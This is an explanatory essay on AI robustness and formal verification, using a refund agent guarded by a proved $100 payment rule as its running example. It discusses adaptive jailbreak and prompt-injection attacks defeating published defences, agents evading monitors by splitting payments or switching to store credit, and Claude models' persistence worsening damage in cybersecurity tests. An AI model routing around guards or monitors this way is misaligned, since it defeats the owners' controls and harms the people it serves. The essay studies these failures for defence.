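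For image classifiers, the best-known way to reduce brittleness is adversarial training. A program alters each training image to increase the classifier's error as much as possible, within a limit on the size of the alteration, and the classifier then trains on the altered image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program finds the worst alteration only approximately. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that the classifier will withstand every alteration within the limit, and developers have to test it against the attacks they know.

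A classifier with moderate average robustness on ordinary test images can have almost no protection on some inputs. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) planted wrong labels on 1 percent of the training images, choosing images that a classifier had trouble distinguishing from another category. After adversarial training, they tried to push the classifier from the planted label back to the original one, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 levels. This worked for 91 percent of the planted images whose wrong label the classifier had learned, while attacks of the same size succeeded on 37 percent of ordinary images. Because the researchers built the planted images to be weak, the 91 percent figure is not an estimate of how often attacks on customers' photos would succeed.

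### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Some Go programs that play far better than any human still have exploitable weaknesses, even though the game's fixed rules and an opponent's few legal moves should favour robustness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent, trained only to beat the program KataGo, that won by exploiting KataGo's errors in evaluating ring-shaped groups of stones. One of the researchers learned the strategy and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

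*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the training data. The original attacker stopped winning, but after further training, which took 8 percent as much computation as the defence, it won 92 percent of games. Another attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 percent.

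The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The final version usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker trained with less than 5 percent as much computation won 81 percent of games. When KataGo searched much further ahead before each move, the last attacker of the nine rounds still won 42 percent of games. The third defence used a different type of neural network, which lost to the same kind of trick.

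The three failed defences show that a system can be superhuman on average and resist every attack it has seen, but still lose to a slight variation on one of them that an amateur could handle. They don't prove that every defence must fail. These attackers could also query KataGo's network on any position, which many real attackers can't do with their targets.

### Defences that fail when attackers adapt

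Published defences for language models have a similar record. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For two defences, the rate was as low as 1 percent with a fixed set of known attacks and above 95 percent with adapted ones. The low figures were accurate for the attacks tested, but they were poor evidence of how the defences would perform against an attacker who adapts to them.

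Safeguards have since improved. In every system it tested, UK AISI found a jailbreak that works across many kinds of harmful request, but the time needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, according to UKTN (2025). In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these costs differed by a factor of more than 100. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no general jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. That cost would deter many attackers, though a better attack could quickly lower it.

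### Whether larger models are less brittle

Larger models are usually less brittle when nobody is searching for the worst input. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that image models' failure rates, averaged over disturbances such as random changes, masks and distorted pictures, fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in weights, falling overall from nearly 50 percent to below 15. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), splitting the same text into unusual tokens lowered scores on a maths test by 21 percent for a model with 4 billion weights and by 16 percent for one with 14 billion.

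The effect of model size is less consistent under deliberate attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion weights. On film reviews, the attacks' success rate fell from almost 100 percent for the smallest model to less than 20 percent for the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another about a fiftieth of its size, and on comparing word lengths, size made no clear difference.

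Larger models needed fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training. But when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained an advantage at every model size tested. That advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) argues that larger models are safer, based on a theoretical result and a comparison of 21 language models, in which those with more capacity better resisted manipulated examples in their prompts. This held only for models that did the task well without manipulation, and one with 3 billion weights slightly outperformed one with 7 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three models that score other models' answers, and the middle-sized one was generally the most robust.

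*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) helps to reconcile these findings by showing that larger models can take more computation to break without being less likely to break. Attacks on the larger models took up to 20 times as much computation, but succeeded about as often as attacks on the smaller ones. None of these measurements sets an upper limit on what a stronger attacker could do.

### Stable answers can be wrong

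A classifier that labels every photo of a lamp "intact" is perfectly stable, since no alteration can change its answer, but it mislabels every damaged lamp. Similarly, when a classifier mislabels a photo, a robustness certificate guarantees only that it will give the same wrong label to altered versions of that photo within the certified range.

Stability can even conflict with the requirement. The refund agent should pay a valid $99 claim at once but ask for approval before paying a $101 claim. An agent that treats the two claims alike is less sensitive to small changes but breaks this rule.

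*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits. It examined a classifier proven to give the original image's correct label for 87 percent of test images, even if every pixel value changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changes of that size can turn one digit into another. The classifier agreed with human judges on only 12 percent of the images that people altered in this way by hand, and on 60 percent of those altered by a program.

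The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier would keep its label, but the specification was wrong because it required the same label even when the digit had changed. The team also found that more robust classifiers disagreed with people more often on such images.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Most tests of AI agents report only how often the agents succeed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured brittleness separately from success rate for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general research tasks and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions and also attempted five rewordings of it. They set the temperature to zero where possible.

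If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and its overall consistency is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, so a perfectly consistent agent can be useless. The measure is still informative, because the shop can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but not from failures that occur at random.

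Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially while overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. Agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two sets of tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.

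Other measurements also show that highly accurate models can still be brittle. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that leading commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open-weight ones when their inputs changed. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), language models scored well below their standard accuracy when they got credit for a question only if they were consistently correct across its rewordings.

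Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score. They calculate a separate safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. The worst violations have severity 1 and mild ones 0.25, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1 percent of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a mild violation in 4 percent. The researchers therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, to keep good results elsewhere from hiding rare disasters. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

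### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent's abilities can also be robust while its goal is wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

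This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. The training reward was correct, but going right earned the same reward as reaching the coin, so training could not distinguish the two goals. In another experiment, an agent trained to find yellow lines in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time.

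Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the error, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that varying the coin's position made the agent follow the coin. But the researchers knew which two goals to separate, whereas nobody can list all the goals that would have produced the same good behaviour when training a customer service agent.

Suppose almost all customers in the refund agent's training had valid claims, and the agent learned to satisfy customers instead of applying the refund policy. If the payment service rejects a $140 payment to a fraudster, a brittle agent might give up, while a more capable one might send two payments of $70. Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because the agent can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes.

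Some robustness tests cannot distinguish useful persistence from harmful persistence. Rabanser and colleagues simulated tool and login errors and measured how often agents still completed their tasks. Agents should work around a brief network failure, but not a deliberate refusal. In the 2026 cybersecurity tests that reached real organisations, the Claude models' persistence and capability made the damage worse.

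There is evidence that consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is not the most typical failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into a consistent part and an inconsistent part:

error = bias² + variance

If the right refund is $50, an agent that always pays $60 has a bias of 10 and no variance. An agent that pays $40 or $60 equally often has no bias and a variance of 100. Both have an average squared error of 100, but only the first makes the same mistake every time.

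In tests of science questions, programming and safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. As models got larger, variance's share of the error fell on easy questions but tended to stay the same or rise on the hardest ones. The researchers expect future failures to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the frontier models they tested date from 2025, and variance's share of the error doesn't show how large the consistent error is.

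Making an agent less erratic also changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent has a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 90. If the shop pays the average of nine independent runs, the variance falls to 10 and the total error falls from 100 to 20. Half of the remaining error is then systematic, and more runs cannot remove it.

### What fewer failures are worth

Robustness still matters. If retraining reduces the failure probability from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the shop should expect 900 fewer overpayments in a million conversations, with or without a proof. When harms are limited and reversible, such a reduction may matter more than a guarantee about a narrow property.

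Consistency can also be a sign of correctness. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) examined 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks. Where agents chose similar tools in a similar order each time, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent where they didn't. Easy tasks probably account for part of this difference, since they make agents both more consistent and more accurate. The shop could still use inconsistency as a warning, because measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

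Reduced brittleness also helps verification. Certified training makes proofs about image classifiers easier, at a cost in accuracy, and a limit on how fast a system's output can change makes each test cover more than one input. A function f has a Lipschitz bound L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × |x − x′|

Suppose a small network uses a parcel's weight, between 0 and 10 kilograms, to set the refund for return postage, which must never exceed $100. Engineers test it at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 9.5 kilograms, and the highest refund is $88. These ten tests alone don't prove that the refund for a 3.2-kilogram parcel stays within the limit, because it could rise sharply between the tested weights.

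If the engineers can prove that the refund changes by at most $20 per kilogram, they can rule out the peak. Every weight is within half a kilogram of a test, so no refund exceeds $88 + $10, or $98. With a bound of $30 per kilogram, the same tests would guarantee only that no refund exceeds $103, and the engineers would need to test at closer intervals.

A grid of tests is impractical for photos, which have too many inputs, so engineers use the bound to certify a region around each image instead. If L bounds the change in a classifier's whole list of scores, and distance has the same meaning as in randomized smoothing, the label cannot change within a distance of

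(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

This calculation takes one run of the network. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary classifier with one built so that L = 1. On the same image, the ordinary classifier had a lead of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. The classifier with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only about 0.34. A large lead is therefore not evidence of robustness unless L is known.

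Multiplying the bounds of a network's layers gives a bound on L for the whole network, but it is often far too high. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never magnifies a difference by nearly that much. Networks designed for this method keep each layer's bound at 1. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended the approach to image models with a billion or more weights and improved on earlier results by 3 percent for small changes and 8 percent for larger ones.

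Language models are much further from such guarantees. Standard attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, so it has no finite Lipschitz bound over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes as large as those the best image networks can tolerate. Stability is also a less suitable goal for text, since adding "not" can reverse a customer's request.

### From less brittle to guaranteed

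The postage network has a guarantee because its engineers stated which inputs the guarantee covers, proved a bound for all of them, and chose a property that matches the harm they want to prevent. The guarantee would fail if they had skipped any of these steps.

If the shop starts accepting parcels of 12 kilograms, the nearest test is 2.5 kilograms away, and the bound allows a refund of $138. If the engineers estimated the limit of $20 per kilogram from their test results, the refund may change faster than that between two tests. Programming errors can also undermine a rigorous method. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a widely used certification program that let it certify a model as robust on 98 percent of test digits, although attacks succeeded within the certified distance. Finally, a limit on each refund does not prevent fraud, because a fraudster can send many parcels.

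Nobody can prove a useful bound on the refund agent's behavior over every message a customer could write, and training it on more rewordings doesn't change this. It is more feasible to prove that the program that carries out the agent's payment calls never makes an unapproved payment, because its inputs are an amount and a record of approvals.

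## Proving the software around the model

The shop can prove that it never pays more than $100 without approval even if it can prove nothing about the language model. The proof covers only the route to the payment service and the guard that checks payment requests. It holds for any text the model might output, so the model's random sampling, size and opacity don't affect it.

### A guard for the $100 rule

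The guard handles each payment request as follows:

1. It reads the amount. If this is $100 or less, it makes the payment.
2. If the amount is higher, it looks for an unused staff approval for this order and this amount.
3. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and makes the payment. Otherwise it rejects the request.

The guard pays only in step 1, where the amount is at most $100, or in step 3, where there is an approval. It therefore never makes an unapproved payment above $100, whatever the model outputs. This protects the shop's money only if three conditions hold.

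Every payment has to pass through the guard. If the agent can run code on a server that stores the payment service's password, it can call the service directly, so only the guard should have the password. A similar condition was not met in the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models reached real organisations, because the test environment had an open internet connection.

Approvals must be impossible to forge. If the guard accepted the words "approved by the manager" in a conversation, a customer could forge an approval by typing them. Staff can instead approve payments in a separate program, which signs each approval with a key that the agent can't access. The guard can't check whether an approval was wise, so an agent could talk a member of staff into approving a fraudulent claim without breaking the rule.

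The guard must also read the same amount that the payment service pays. In much of Europe, "1,400" means 1.4. If the guard reads it that way and the payment service does not, $1,400 leaves the account without approval. The guard can avoid this by converting the text to a whole number of cents and sending that number to the payment service.

To enforce a limit per customer, the guard has to record earlier payments. Suppose two $60 requests from the same customer arrive together, and their sum exceeds the limit. If the guard checks both before it records either, it compares each with a total of zero and approves $120 in total. A proof has to cover every possible order of these steps. The usual remedy is to process each customer's requests one at a time.

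A guard of this kind can't enforce "treat customers fairly", because the amount and the approval don't show whether a decision was fair. The shop could use a second language model to judge each conversation, but enforcement would then be only as reliable as that model. A program could enforce a narrower rule, such as giving the same refund to all customers with the same product, fault and purchase date, but an agent could follow that rule and still be unfair, for instance by giving some customers wrong advice about how to claim.

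### Backup controllers and shields

The guard can check each request separately because it can always refuse a payment, and refusing never breaks the $100 rule. A moving vehicle has no action that is always safe. Suppose a warehouse cart moves along a row of cells towards a wall. Before each step, its controller can raise or lower the speed by one or leave it unchanged, and the cart then moves as many cells as its speed. At speed 2 with four free cells ahead, the cart can accelerate to 3 without hitting anything. But it then has one free cell left and will hit the wall even if it brakes to 2, so a program that blocked only the final step would act too late.

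The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses two controllers. A complex one is normally in charge, and a simple one that engineers can prove safe takes over when necessary. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the simpler control rules of the older 747.

The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent an accident. At speed 2, the complex controller might accelerate to speed 3 and move the cart three cells in the next step. Braking from speed 3 takes another 2 + 1 cells, so the simple controller must take over whenever fewer than six cells are free. The proof covers the simple controller, the switch and the cart's movements, while the complex controller can be a neural network of any size.

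A shield lets the learning system choose its actions but removes the unsafe ones. With four free cells at speed 2, the shield would forbid acceleration and allow the cart to brake or keep its speed. Mohammed Alshiekh, Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for reinforcement learning in 2018. To build one, a program starts with every state in which no accident has happened. It deletes each state where every action could lead to an accident or to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing more can be deleted. Every remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to a remaining state, and the shield allows only such actions. A cart that starts in one of these states therefore never hits the wall, even while it is learning by trial and error.

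If the surroundings are random, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. Probabilistic shields, which Nils Jansen, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues described in 2020, use a Markov decision process to calculate the lowest achievable probability of an accident after each action, within a fixed number of steps. They allow an action if

δ × its risk ≤ the lowest risk of any action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If three actions have risks of 0.1, 0.15 and 5 percent and δ is 0.5, the shield removes only the third. This rule always leaves at least one action, but it doesn't limit the total risk. If the safest action has a risk of 40 percent, the shield allows it, and small risks can add up over many steps.

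All these designs need a correct model of the surroundings, and a shield built this way also needs a list of their possible states. Engineers can write such a list for the cart, but not for an agent that reads email and browses the web. Guards for language-model agents therefore mostly check a single action or a few steps ahead.

### Claude's proofs about compiled code

A guard also depends on the software it uses. Suppose a library that reads payment requests has a memory error that lets an overlong request overwrite part of the guard's memory. An attacker might use this to take over the guard and steal the payment password. The three-step proof would not detect the error because it assumes the library works.

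Proving the absence of such errors used to take too much work for most software. seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, has been proved to do exactly what its specification says, but the specification alone took experts years (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a much faster approach. Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem and used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

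The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and report any crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests for open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for any input under 64 MB, each compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). Claude proved this for 239 test programs in a few weeks, and the small core of the proof assistant Rocq checked every proof.

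A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of the possible files under 64 MB, because their number has more than 150 million digits, but the proofs cover all of them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

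While trying to prove the programs correct, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and wrote fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The original code violated some of the properties Claude was trying to prove, which is strong evidence that the properties were not trivial.

The guarantee applies only to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a single-threaded program that contains all the code it needs. It does not cover errors caused by several threads running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or hardware faults. EconoTimes adds that the libraries may have other bugs. An image library that turned every photo black would satisfy the no-crash property. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so the figure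 of 123 libraries does not show how often Claude succeeds.

Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format. Many other programs have no such exact description of what they should do.

Most servers don't use RISC-V processors, and the same library compiled for another processor is a different program. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86 processors, which are much more common but have instructions that are harder to model. In November, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs about the encryption code of the messaging app Signal, compiled for ARM processors. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of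 proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The proofs show, among other things, that an attacker who steals current keys still can't read earlier messages.

### Why code is easier to prove than weights

A program of 18,000 instructions is easier to verify than many networks with fewer weights because its parts repeat in a regular way. Suppose a loop copies a message into a buffer one byte at a time, and before each copy it checks that the position i is smaller than the buffer's length. A proof needs to consider only one pass through the loop. If i was within the buffer before, the check keeps it there, so the loop is safe whether the message is ten bytes long or 60 million. Programmers also divide code into functions, and once someone has proved what a function does, they can use that result wherever the function appears.

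A trained network has no such loop over its neurons. Each neuron has its own weights, so a verifier can't reuse one argument for all of them. Programmers usually have a reason to think their code works, and a proof can make that reason precise. Training produces weights without providing such a reason.

Code also often has a requirement that is easy to state. For example, nearly every program should avoid writing outside its own memory. But avoiding memory errors is only a small part of what people want from a language model. The program that runs the refund agent could be proved never to write outside its memory and still send the guard a request to pay a fraudster $90.

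*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, an essay by a supporter of formal methods, calls proofs about the learned component a "nonstarter". It treats the short proofs about max-finding transformers as roughly a negative result, because similar proofs for leading models would require too many resources. Calling such proofs a nonstarter is fair for language models but too sweeping for small networks, such as those used for aircraft collision avoidance.

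### What a checked proof still assumes

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs suits language models because the mistakes they make do little harm. If a model invents a false step, the proof checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. But the checker does not protect against proving a statement that doesn't mean what people intended.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which researchers asked a language model to formalise a deliberately wrong claim, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim never applies, and a checker accepts a proof of it. A specification for the guard could go wrong in the same way. If it describes amounts as numbers from 0 to 100, every guard satisfies the rule about payments above $100, because the specification contains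 no such payments.

The formal description of the program can be wrong too. When another team asked Claude to formally describe part of etcd, a database, Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original research paper on the underlying method. This passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. In the same team's tests, descriptions by leading AI models scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

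Proofs about compiled code reduce this problem, since they concern the instructions the processor runs and don't rely on a compiler. Another approach is to test the description against the real program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from Python's main implementation into the proof language Lean, line by line, and compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A second agent then reviewed the work. They have completed 4,071 functions, or about 16 percent of the code, and filed 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for crashes or memory corruption. A proof about the copy might still not hold for real Python, because the tests could miss a rare difference between the two.

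Errors can also come from software that the proof assumes is correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzz testing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which the program needs to run. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, therefore wants people to state which properties they have proved and what the proofs assume, rather than call software "formally verified". The shop would then claim that its guard makes no unapproved payment above $100 if the three conditions hold, not that its refund agent is verified.

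### Guards for language-model agents in practice

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues identify monitoring agents while they run as the most mature way to enforce rules. In one study of household agents, it reduced unsafe actions by about 65 percent. But its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences, so it can miss a harmful plan whose steps are each harmless, like the four $90 payments.

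Someone also has to turn the rules into formulas. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. Most of the rest would lead a monitor to enforce the wrong rule. The shop would be much safer having an engineer write the $100 rule by hand than having a model translate the whole refund policy, though this limits the guard to short, precise rules.

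Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that agents finish their tasks safely. In one study on τ-bench, 94 percent of unsafe actions were blocked, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. For example, an agent blocked from paying $140 might instead cancel the order and issue store credit.

An agent that keeps trying may also get past an imperfect monitor, whereas the proved guard rejects an unapproved request for $140 every time. But the guard covers only payments and can't ensure that the agent does its job. The shop should therefore count both blocked actions and tasks that agents complete correctly without breaking a rule.

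These figures are uncertain. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the survey's nine main claims the lowest grade for certainty because each comes from one or two studies in narrow fields. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies, plus ten relevant papers they had missed the first time. The result about blocked actions comes from one study, and stronger agents may respond better when a guard refuses a request.

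### What experts expect from formal methods

Security specialists give guards and proofs a fairly high priority. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank areas of work by importance. Permission systems for AI agents, which control what an agent may do and record its actions, came third. Formal verification of security properties, such as preventing an AI system from sending data out without permission, came ninth. The group was small, and one co-author co-founded a company whose products closely match both recommendations. RAND, the research organisation behind the ranking, told its independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to look for bias.

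In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software testing tool, argues against three hopes for formal methods in AI. The first is the hope of proving properties of a model's weights. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for the tools, and that proofs that treat its arithmetic as exact don't apply to the real system. Size is still a barrier for language models. But some methods do account for rounding, though they certify less, so the claim about arithmetic is too strong.

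Hatfield-Dodds also doubts proofs that rely on a model of the world, as in the debate about guaranteed safe AI, because someone still has to show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong. Engineers need this kind of analysis for the refund guard too, since it is how they would notice that store credit bypasses the guard. But once they have found the routes by which money can leave, a proof can cover every request on those routes, which a list of threats can't do.

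The last objection is to replacing general AI with verified tools. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but expects explicit programs to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. A tool also becomes an agent as soon as someone runs it in a loop that uses it to choose the best next action and then carries that action out. AI-written proofs have since made verified software much cheaper, but nobody has written an explicit program that interprets customers' complaints as well as a language model does. This objection doesn't apply to the guard, because the shop keeps the language model and verifies only the program that controls its payments. Hatfield-Dodds still considers verification an important part of a wider set of methods.

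*beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* likewise treats proof as one of several layers of defence, since an attacker may use a side channel the specification leaves out, such as the time a program takes to respond. The essay suggests letting an AI system affect the world only through code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification written by the system's overseers. This gatekeeper rejects any code it can't verify, so the theorems about undecidable programs don't rule it out.

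According to the 2025 essay, this would work mainly for programs that calculate an output from an input, and specifications for programs that act on their surroundings were a distant prospect. The proofs of October 2026 already go somewhat further, because they include a model of how each program interacts with Linux. A payment guard also acts on its surroundings, but its specification needs to cover only amounts, approvals and a record of payments. An agent that sends emails would need a specification of which messages are harmful, which a proof checker can't supply.
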